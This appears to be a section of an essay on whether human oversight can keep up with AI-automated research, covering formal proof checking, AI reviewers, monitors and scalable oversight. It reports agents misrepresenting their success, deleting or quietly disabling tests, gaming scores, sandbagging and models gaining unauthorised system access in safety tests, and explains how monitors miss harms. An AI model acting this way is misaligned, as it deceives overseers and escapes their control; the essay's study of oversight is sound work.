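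Waiting times can still mislead. An experiment might spend 30 hours waiting for a reviewer and 20 waiting for chips, but if the chips are always busy, faster reviews will only send new experiments to the back of the chip queue sooner. To find the bottleneck, the company would have to change something and measure the effect. It could randomly give some teams extra review time, some extra chips, some both and some neither, and compare how much each team's work improved the models. Researchers have already proposed randomising compute budgets, and adding review time to that experiment would cost little by comparison.

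| If the main limit is | More review time would | More chips would | One would also see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Speed up progress | Add to the pile of unread results | Important work sitting unread during office hours |
| Computing power | Change little | Speed up progress | Approved experiments queuing for machines |
| Low-value output | Get more work accepted, with little effect on the models | Produce more of the same | Accepted work that nobody uses later |
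| Diminishing returns | Help less with each addition | Help less with each addition | Smaller gains from each result, even on the most important problems |

Extra reviewers in the experiment would speed up the work even if they approved everything they were sent, so the company would have to plant known errors among the results and count how many the reviewers caught.

Anthropic could probably fill in some of this already. Among the things METR saw and couldn't publish were details of the company's bottlenecks.

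## Does the limit disappear when results can be checked by machine? The case of mathematics

A company has to plant errors to find out whether its reviewers would notice them, because usually no machine can determine which results are right. Mathematics is often an exception, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. People should therefore find it easier to keep up with AI in mathematics than in any other field, and a limit that remains there probably applies elsewhere too.

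### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in a mix of prose and formulas, leave out steps an expert could fill in, and rely on other experts to notice mistakes. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in full detail. An author writes the *statement* of a theorem and then a *proof* of it. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked.

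AI can now do most of the translation into Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. It doesn't matter much if the same model found the proof and translated it, because Lean's kernel checks the steps independently of the model.

The software can still go wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, mentions a recent "soundness bug", which could let a false proof through. An untrustworthy author might also tamper with the files. For high-risk cases, including proofs from untrusted AI, Lean's manual recommends a stricter procedure. A person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel or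 a second checker, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

### What a person still has to confirm

No version of this check can show whether the statement means what people think it means. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious translation into Lean replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

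That mistake would be found because nobody could prove the statement, but other mistakes wouldn't be. Suppose the statement mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

An expert would spot either slip in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Axiom, an AI company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic"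 groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because many errors in the definitions would have made the theorem false, but it does not rule out an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

People can also read too much into a correct check. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. A single counterexample disproves it, and Lean checked one. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's six papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist. A reader who hears that "the proof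 is checked in Lean" could easily assume the check covered all six papers.

Definitions deserve extra care because later proofs build on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, and think a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

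### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote the next day that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades (*Open No More*, 2026).

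Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which could save a great deal of human time. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a research paper by hand, and 2 hours to check that a formal statement matches the paper. Checking the roughly 325 papers with Lean code by hand would take 13,000 hours, or six and a half working years. Checking only their formal statements would take 650 hours, or about four months. The other 400 or so papers would still take nearly eight years to check by hand.

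At $100 an hour, checking one paper by hand would cost $4,000. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that finding a result costs $100 to $1,000, not counting the problems the model failed to solve. So without formal proofs, checking could soon account for most of the cost of a new theorem.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, and the error would not have spread to the other two papers. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

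But in about 38 of 290 cases, the Lean code that OpenAI did provide doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Xena had no reason to expect problems, but five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

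Even running the check can take more memory than one person's computer has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code and asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, to look at it. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What stays scarce when proofs are cheap

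In 1985, when Fortnow was a new graduate student, his adviser asked him to read a difficult manuscript. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). Someone who knows only that Lean accepted a proof similarly lacks the intuition behind it, and hasn't spent hours working through the steps.

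Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made this their main objection to the AI companies in September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's release. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until it was fit for a textbook. AI can produce the solution without anyone having the insight. The medallists add that ideas from AI would "never become fully alive" without people willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

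More than 7,200 people signed within five days. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. On this view, mathematicians can build on a machine's formally verified proof in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded output for decades. Proofs and Prompts published both replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

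Nguyen is right about relying on a theorem. An engineer who uses one needs to know what it says and that it is true, and Lean can establish that it is true. The medallists' case is stronger for people who direct research, because they will find it hard to choose the next problem, or to see that a correct statement is pointless, if they don't know why the last result was true. People oversee research partly by setting its goals, so they need more than a guarantee of correctness.

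STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has faced this problem in practice. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. It received 1,665, according to its list of submissions. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 if there were 800 submissions.

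As remedies, the committee limited each author to five papers, made all submissions public and named their authors, partly so that people would stand behind their work. Authors may use AI, and so may reviewers, including to help check correctness. But an author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

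A talk is a quick test of understanding. Watching every talk once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, far less than reading the papers. The test is imperfect because authors may use AI to organise the talk, and someone who had rehearsed well might do better than a nervous expert, particularly since nobody can ask questions of a recording. The committee calls its rules experiments and intends to keep the ones that work.

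Hiring committees have the same difficulty, because a long list of papers no longer shows that a candidate understands much. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This cap partly answers Doğan, since a candidate would gain little from a fourth paper. It also keeps the reading manageable, because a committee with 100 candidates would have at most 300 recent works to look at, however many the candidates had produced with AI.

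### How quickly people catch up

When a result is important enough, people can come to understand it quickly. In late October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. It says that for some fixed c above 0, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's model found a method whose running time is roughly

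2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. Fortnow (2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity) advised readers to start with O'Donnell's version. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. About a month later, Cook (2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*) reported an even simpler refutation. By then, a blogger with a doctorate in physics had outlined the argument for general readers (Siggy, 2026, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*).

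Researchers accepted the result before they understood it, though. Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". The result also left people plenty to do. Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow notes, but researchers now need new reasons to think so.

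Bill Gasarch, who co-writes Fortnow's blog, needed only five days to explain one of the results from OpenAI's October release. The model had shown that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The previous best result, that four aren't enough, came from building a large network of points. The model instead proved that any such five-colouring would imply another with more regular structure, and then ruled that one out, though Gasarch had assumed that it had searched for a larger network (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026). People had studied regular colourings before, but had not used them this way.

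Sometimes the people who publish an AI-generated result work to understand it first. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network and it makes no random choices, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas, in effect acting as supervisors, so readers got an account that people had already understood.

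These cases are probably not typical. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was so central that leading experts dropped other work to study its refutation. The October release covered 372 problems, and some of them must matter to only a handful of people. Five such people can't digest twenty new theorems in a week. AI may help by explaining the proofs, and Fortnow already recommends that readers ask it when they get stuck, but they still need time to read the explanations.

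### The shortage that formal checking removes

Formal checking mainly removes one of the three shortages that can make people the bottleneck, the shortage of time, and only for checking whether proofs are correct. People still have to compare the statements and definitions with their intended meaning, but this usually takes much less time than checking the proofs.

Machine checking also partly makes up for a shortage of understanding. A person can safely rely on a checked theorem without being able to follow its proof, provided they understand the statement. They still need expertise to judge whether the theorem is interesting and where it leads. Machine checking doesn't help with a shortage of authority, because Lean can't decide which papers a conference accepts or whom a university hires. Mathematicians can now be almost certain of noticing a false step in a proof, but they have no comparable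 protection against a misleading definition.

Few other fields could check results by machine even to this extent. A theorem's statement specifies everything that must be proved, so a computer can check a proof without any information about the outside world. By contrast, whether a web filter improves a language model depends on facts about the data, the model and its users, which nobody can derive from definitions. Most other fields therefore rely on weaker checks.

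| Check | What a pass establishes | How a wrong conclusion can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement doesn't mean what people think |
| Benchmark score | The model did well on these questions | The questions were in its training data, or an agent gamed the score |
| Replication | The first result probably wasn't luck | The repeat has the same flaw as the original |
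| Laboratory measurement | The prediction held for these samples under these conditions | The samples were contaminated, or the result doesn't carry over to patients |

Benchmarks come closest to Lean in speed, but a high score only supports the claim people care about and doesn't prove it. Replication takes about as much computing or laboratory time as the original experiment, so if experiments come to need less of either, replication will too. Computing can't replace a laboratory measurement, which tests a claim against the world but may take months.

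Even in mathematics, an ordinary program can check only certain kinds of answers. Epoch AI limits its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems to those whose solutions a program can verify, but still waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the headline count.

Software comes closest to an exception, because people can prove that a program meets a formal specification. Such proofs could help people check some of the code that agents write in AI research. But somebody has to write the specification, and nobody knows how to write one for many of the properties that matter most in an AI system, such as honesty.

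## Can AI do the checking on people's behalf?

Where nobody can write a formal specification, a company short of reviewers can have AI models read the work and pass on only what seems to need human review. Ten reviewers who can check 120 reports a day might then cover thousands. But they would never see most of those reports, so they will usually miss any error the checking model misses.

### AI reviewers

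Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that Claude's review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the review would have added to what they caught. However, the analysis covers only bugs that caused an incident, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Claude would have raised.

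The gain also depends on how people respond to having an AI reviewer. Suppose people catch 60% of serious errors and the model catches a third of the errors they miss, for a combined rate of 73%. If people read less carefully because the model has already checked the code, and catch only 40% themselves, the combined rate falls to 60%, the same as people achieved without the model. They still see the code and the model's comments, but they can't tell from the comments whether the model missed a bug.

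### Monitors that pass on suspicious cases

A monitor watches what agents do and either stops an action or refers it to a person. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic therefore added an auto mode, in which a monitor made of classifiers (models that sort actions into allowed and not allowed) decides instead. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than having people click "OK" every few steps, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions in a test.

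Anthropic also monitors the agents its own staff use. In August 2026, it blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the figures, monitors covered all agent actions and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Around 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's busiest platform alone. Even at an hour per case, 50 reviews would take little more than one person's working week.

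The block rate is the share of all decisions that the monitor stopped. The detection rate is the share of *harmful* decisions that it stopped, and nobody can calculate it from the block rate alone. If agents make 47 million decisions and the monitor blocks 1,000, any row of this illustrative table could be true.

| Harmful decisions | Harmful decisions blocked | Harmless decisions blocked | Detection rate |
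|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 990 | 10 | 90% |
| 9,900 | 990 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 910 | 90% |

In the second case, nearly 9,000 harmful decisions go through. A falling block rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean the agents have improved or the monitor has got worse. Park notes that outsiders would need to know what share of known misbehaviour the monitors detect, and would need an independent party to test the monitors.

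Even a published detection rate needs a reliable standard to be measured against. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both miss. The method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

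False alarms use up the human time that monitors are meant to save. Self-assessment has a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were harmful, a monitor with that false-positive rate and a 78% detection rate would raise about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take people about 900 hours, so Claude also gives each case a priority score.

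In the spring of 2026, human review became a bottleneck in the part of Anthropic's training where models practise on tasks and earn rewards. Automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but a person had to rule on each flag, and Anthropic did not have enough people to do it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how faulty tasks appeared faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

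People see only the cases a monitor flags, so a monitor that has stopped working can look like one that has found nothing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months on one system, while contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models. A routine test message that should always trigger the classifiers would have exposed the fault on the first day.

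Even a monitor that works perfectly can also miss problems in activity it doesn't cover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most tests it only used software to review a sample of the records afterwards. It has since added a classifier to its own tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

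### Choosing what people read

A company can also have AI sort the work by importance and give people only the highest-stakes part. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), which proposes rules for overseeing very capable coding agents, recommends focusing human effort on decisions, "which are rare", and leaving the many routine changes to mechanical checks wherever possible. Under its rules, agents may propose changing an earlier decision, but an accountable person makes the final decision. Oversight then takes less effort per change as the number of changes rises, so people have less reason to skip it when they are busy.

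People read in full only the decisions that the sorting model labels as important, so they miss any important decision it labels as routine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are important, and the model flags 90 of them and nothing else. The other ten are among the 9,910 decisions that nobody plans to read. If people read a random 100 of those, they have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten.

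The web filter that made a model worse in Zulu could easily be one of the ten, because an agent would probably describe it as a small improvement to the average score. A company could reduce this risk with a clear rule that a person must look at any change that affects what a score measures or who benefits from a model, even if the agent describes the change as small.

### Overseeing a hundred papers at once

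Some tools give people an overview of the whole output instead of a selection. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built one for the papers of FARS, an automated research system. Starting on 12 February 2026, FARS ran for more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller studied the first 103.

Their tool shows each paper as a dot on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. The dot's colour shows the paper's score from an automated reviewer, and its size shows how different the paper is from the others. Other views show how subjects and scores change over time, which fields do worst, and which weaknesses tend to occur together. A supervisor can start with the spread of scores, look for recurring faults, and then choose papers to read in full.

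The views do show patterns that are hard to notice one paper at a time. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, too few statistical checks and missing references to related work. Pal and Mueller conclude that the stronger papers differ from the weaker ones mainly in rigour, not novelty. A supervisor could change the system's instructions once, which would take far less time than correcting the same fault in dozens of papers.

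But the scores and the lists of weaknesses come from the same automated reviewer. If it fails to detect that benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, none of the views will show the fault, and an affected paper may look like one of the best. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so small scoring errors could also change which ones a person reads. Pal and Mueller say that the tool doesn't validate scientific claims, and that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

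A supervisor who doubts the overview needs to go back to the original work, but often can't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Agents' own summaries aren't a reliable substitute for these records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

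### Supervising a stronger system

All these arrangements become less reliable if the checking model can't follow the work. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to judge, with AI's help, work they couldn't judge alone.

In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. One might argue that the stricter web filter is better, and the other that its two-point gain came from benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. The second model points to pages that it says contain the questions, and the judge only has to check those pages rather than search all the training data. Debate therefore relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find.

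Another approach is to break a task into parts small enough to check, so that nobody has to judge the whole task at once. In the filter experiment, a weaker model or a person could separately check whether the two models were the same size, whether the benchmark overlapped with the training text, and whether the gain was larger than chance variation.

*Automation collapse*, an essay on automating AI safety research, lists known problems with such methods. In a debate, a model may detect that a long argument contains a flaw but be unable to locate it, so the judge can't confirm it. People may also make the same mistake however a question is phrased. And a long process may be unsafe even if a person approves every step.

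Weaker models can also supervise stronger ones directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied how often this succeeds in four games between an overseer and the system it oversees. It measures capability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points behind an opponent should score about one point in eleven games. When the overseer was 400 points behind in general capability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden identities), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The chances fell further with stronger systems.

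These estimates are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but each adds another chance to fail. Suppose one large step succeeds 40% of the time. If two smaller steps each succeed 65% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 42% of the time. Four steps at 85% each raise that to 52%, but eight at 91% each lower it to 47%, so four steps are best in this example. Engels derives the best number of steps for each set of conditions.

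The games are a harsh test because the overseen system is trying to win, whereas most mistakes in research are probably unintentional. But success rates near 10% would be far too low for a company that had to rely on the overseer alone. Oversight succeeded much more often in Debate than in the other games, but it still failed almost half the time.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports better results for a less ambitious goal. The user chooses an acceptable rate of violations, and a group of weaker overseers penalises a stronger agent's risky actions. The method adjusts how cautious the agent has to be in response to observed violations. With a target of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% on software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games that test ethical behaviour. The main guarantee depends on somebody learning after each step whether it was a violation, which in research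 may take months or never happen. The method also controls a long-run average, so it is poorly suited to very rare disasters.

### Judging the work or how it was made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about automated research on AI safety, distinguishes between judging an *output* and judging the *process* that produced it. For example, someone who doesn't understand string theory can't check a textbook on it, but can find out that respected professors wrote it and that other physicists use it. Most judgements combine the two, and people need more evidence about the process when they are less able to judge the output.

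When researchers review each other's work, they usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to do honest research and not just to please the reviewer, and they rely on this. Carlsmith points out that evidence of honest intent may be harder to get for an AI system. A person might therefore have to inspect a model's paper more closely than an equally good paper by a colleague.

Carlsmith thinks people can judge AI work most easily when the aim is to raise a number, less easily in ordinary experimental science, and least easily in conceptual research, where often people can only think about the argument. Human experts already disagree about which safety research is good. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve oversight, for example by testing ways to catch deceptive models. People could then use these better methods to judge conceptual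 work.

*Automation collapse* questions how much testing can achieve. It describes three ways to divide the work between people and AI. In the simplest, people design a safety method and AI fills in the details. In the second, AI invents the method and people judge it by the results of tests they already understand. In the third, people also check the AI's reasoning and any new kinds of experiment it has designed.

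The essay argues that the middle arrangement ends up being the same as the first. Suppose an agent invents a way to train honest models, and every model trained that way passes the company's honesty tests. The company still needs a reason to believe that a dishonest model would have failed. If people don't check the agent's reasoning, they have to supply that reason themselves, which means justifying the whole arrangement, including the agent and the tests, just as they would have to justify a method of their own. People can avoid this by checking the agent's reasoning, but that gives them a great deal of difficult material to read.

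The replies to the essay mostly refine its argument. One commenter restates it more simply, saying that people can examine a process before running it or examine its output, and either way they need an argument linking what they saw to the conclusion they want. Another asks why the same reasoning doesn't make the last arrangement collapse too, since people would need grounds for trusting their own judgement of the AI's arguments. The essay accepts that a method which collapses in this way can still be useful and may make progress much faster. It also suggests looking for a less automated version, which would be easier to analyse and secure.

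Carlsmith's view is less opposed to this than it may seem. Scientists have a fairly good record of learning from experiments whose interpretation they had to argue for, and much of the assurance work doesn't grow with the number of results. If a person spends 200 hours establishing that a test is sound, and agents then use it to sort 10,000 candidate methods, that comes to just over a minute of the person's time per method. But Anthropic's agents found ways to game the score in the weak-to-strong experiment, and each time agents find one, somebody has to redo part of those 200 hours of work.

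### Relying on what the model writes

Much of the evidence about how a model produced its work comes from the reasoning it writes before it answers. In some of the coding sessions Zhang studied, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway. A monitor that read only their final messages would probably have missed this.

The written reasoning helps only if it matches the model's real reasons. Anthropic tries not to train its models on the reasoning they write, because this might teach them to hide what they are doing. Before the April freeze, it discovered that some training runs had accidentally used this reasoning, and traced the accidents to several faults in its training setup. It has since added technical safeguards to make them less likely.

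Carlsmith also considers models that deliberately do worse research than they could, known as *sandbagging*. Even a careful reviewer might miss this, because reviewers look for faults in the work they are given. If an agent gives up on a good idea and reports that a worse one failed, every sentence in its report may be true. A company could look for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks many times, changing only the stated purpose, and comparing the results. But it would have to guess which purposes might affect the model's effort.

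### Where the checking ends

If one model checks another's work, the checking model must also be checked. Anthropic's agents work under monitors, which the company assesses in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the same assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

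Another check is useful only if it can catch errors the others miss, and two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors. Outside reviewers have different blind spots, but if they see only the company's report, they can't find errors the company didn't notice and so left out.

The chain of checks can end wherever the right answer doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In mathematics, a formal proof check can establish correctness. In other fields, a person can look at the raw data, an experiment can succeed or fail, or a company can plant errors in places it already knows.

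Testing a checker with planted errors can make the human work manageable. If the checker finds all of 300 randomly chosen planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind, whether agents produce a thousand reports a week or a million. The test doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so people would still need to read some unflagged reports in full. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changed, which now happens every few months at the leading companies.

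## Does the person in the loop still understand the work?

A company can plant errors to test its human reviewers as well as its AI ones. It would need to repeat the test, because people who supervise automation for a long time may get worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As a system does more, its operators practice the work less and know less about what the system is doing, so they are badly prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

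Suppose a reviewer reads 12 reports a day. If 5% of reports contain a serious error, the reviewer comes across about three of these a week. If agents improve until only one report in 1,000 contains a serious error, the reviewer comes across one every four months and may well stop looking for them.

That can still be a good trade. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors at the 5% rate lets 20 bad reports in every 1,000 through. With the better agents, only one gets through even if the reviewer catches nothing. The lost skill matters if that one error does far more harm than the others, or if the agents suddenly get worse, such as after a change of model. Bainbridge's argument is about rare failures like these.

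### Approving without reading

The person supervising an agent is often also the person waiting for it to finish, so every careful check delays their own work. Constant requests for approval also wear down people's attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. A high approval rate, such as the 93% among users of Claude Code, doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that better signs are reviewers getting faster while approving just as often, or spending no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.

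Even an alert reviewer may trust the machine too much. People tend to accept automated suggestions, even wrong ones (automation bias), and they agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). In studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

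In the filter project, the agent might plan to remove the benchmark's questions from the training data but write code that removes only exact copies. A researcher who reads the plan and sees the tests pass would have no reason to look further.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, notes that most research on oversight has looked at conventional AI. Those systems typically give a person one prediction or score to judge. Someone supervising an agent has far more to read, so these biases are probably at least as strong with agents, but that is partly a guess.

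### When people catch an agent's errors

Almost every automated research system that Ding and colleagues surveyed keeps some human checkpoint. They argue that this checkpoint is a stage of the research and that its reliability has to be tested. Developers often call a human check a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what they can see, or how often they are right.

A list of approvals can't show whether the reviewer understands the work. If 95% of reports are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad reports but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones is right only 88.5% of the time.

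Ding and colleagues conclude that people catch errors only if they can see the part of the work that contains them, trust the agent about as much as it deserves, and have someone record how well they tell good work from bad. An experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) illustrates the first condition. When a coding agent received human feedback based only on its programs' visible behavior, it never completed a full task, because the bugs were in the code's internal logic. Feedback worked once it drew on the code itself.

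Getting people to trust an agent the right amount is hard. Explanations help only under some conditions. One debugging exercise, meant to show people a model's weaknesses, made them rely on it less overall but no better at judging when to rely on it. People who overestimate their own skill tend to ignore good advice. In a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado (2026), people who treated an AI as an authority on prediction gave up guaranteed rewards, even after its predictions had failed.

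Changing the decision itself may work better. In another large study that Ding and colleagues cite, an AI narrowed people's options to a calibrated set and let them choose from it. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

### Skills that fade and knowledge that never forms

People can lose their general research skills, and they can also lack the detailed knowledge of a project that comes from doing the work themselves.

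The best evidence on skill concerns learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and that they weren't significantly faster on average. This shows that AI can keep people from gaining a skill, which isn't the same as experts losing one. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is a poor guide to how well somebody would spot a flawed experiment.

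Detailed knowledge of the work is easier to lose than skill, because a researcher who delegates the work may never acquire it. Someone who built the web filter by hand would remember which sites caused trouble, while an equally good programmer who asked an agent to build it might not know that one of those sites reprints the benchmark's questions. Regular practice without AI would maintain the researcher's skill but wouldn't provide this knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

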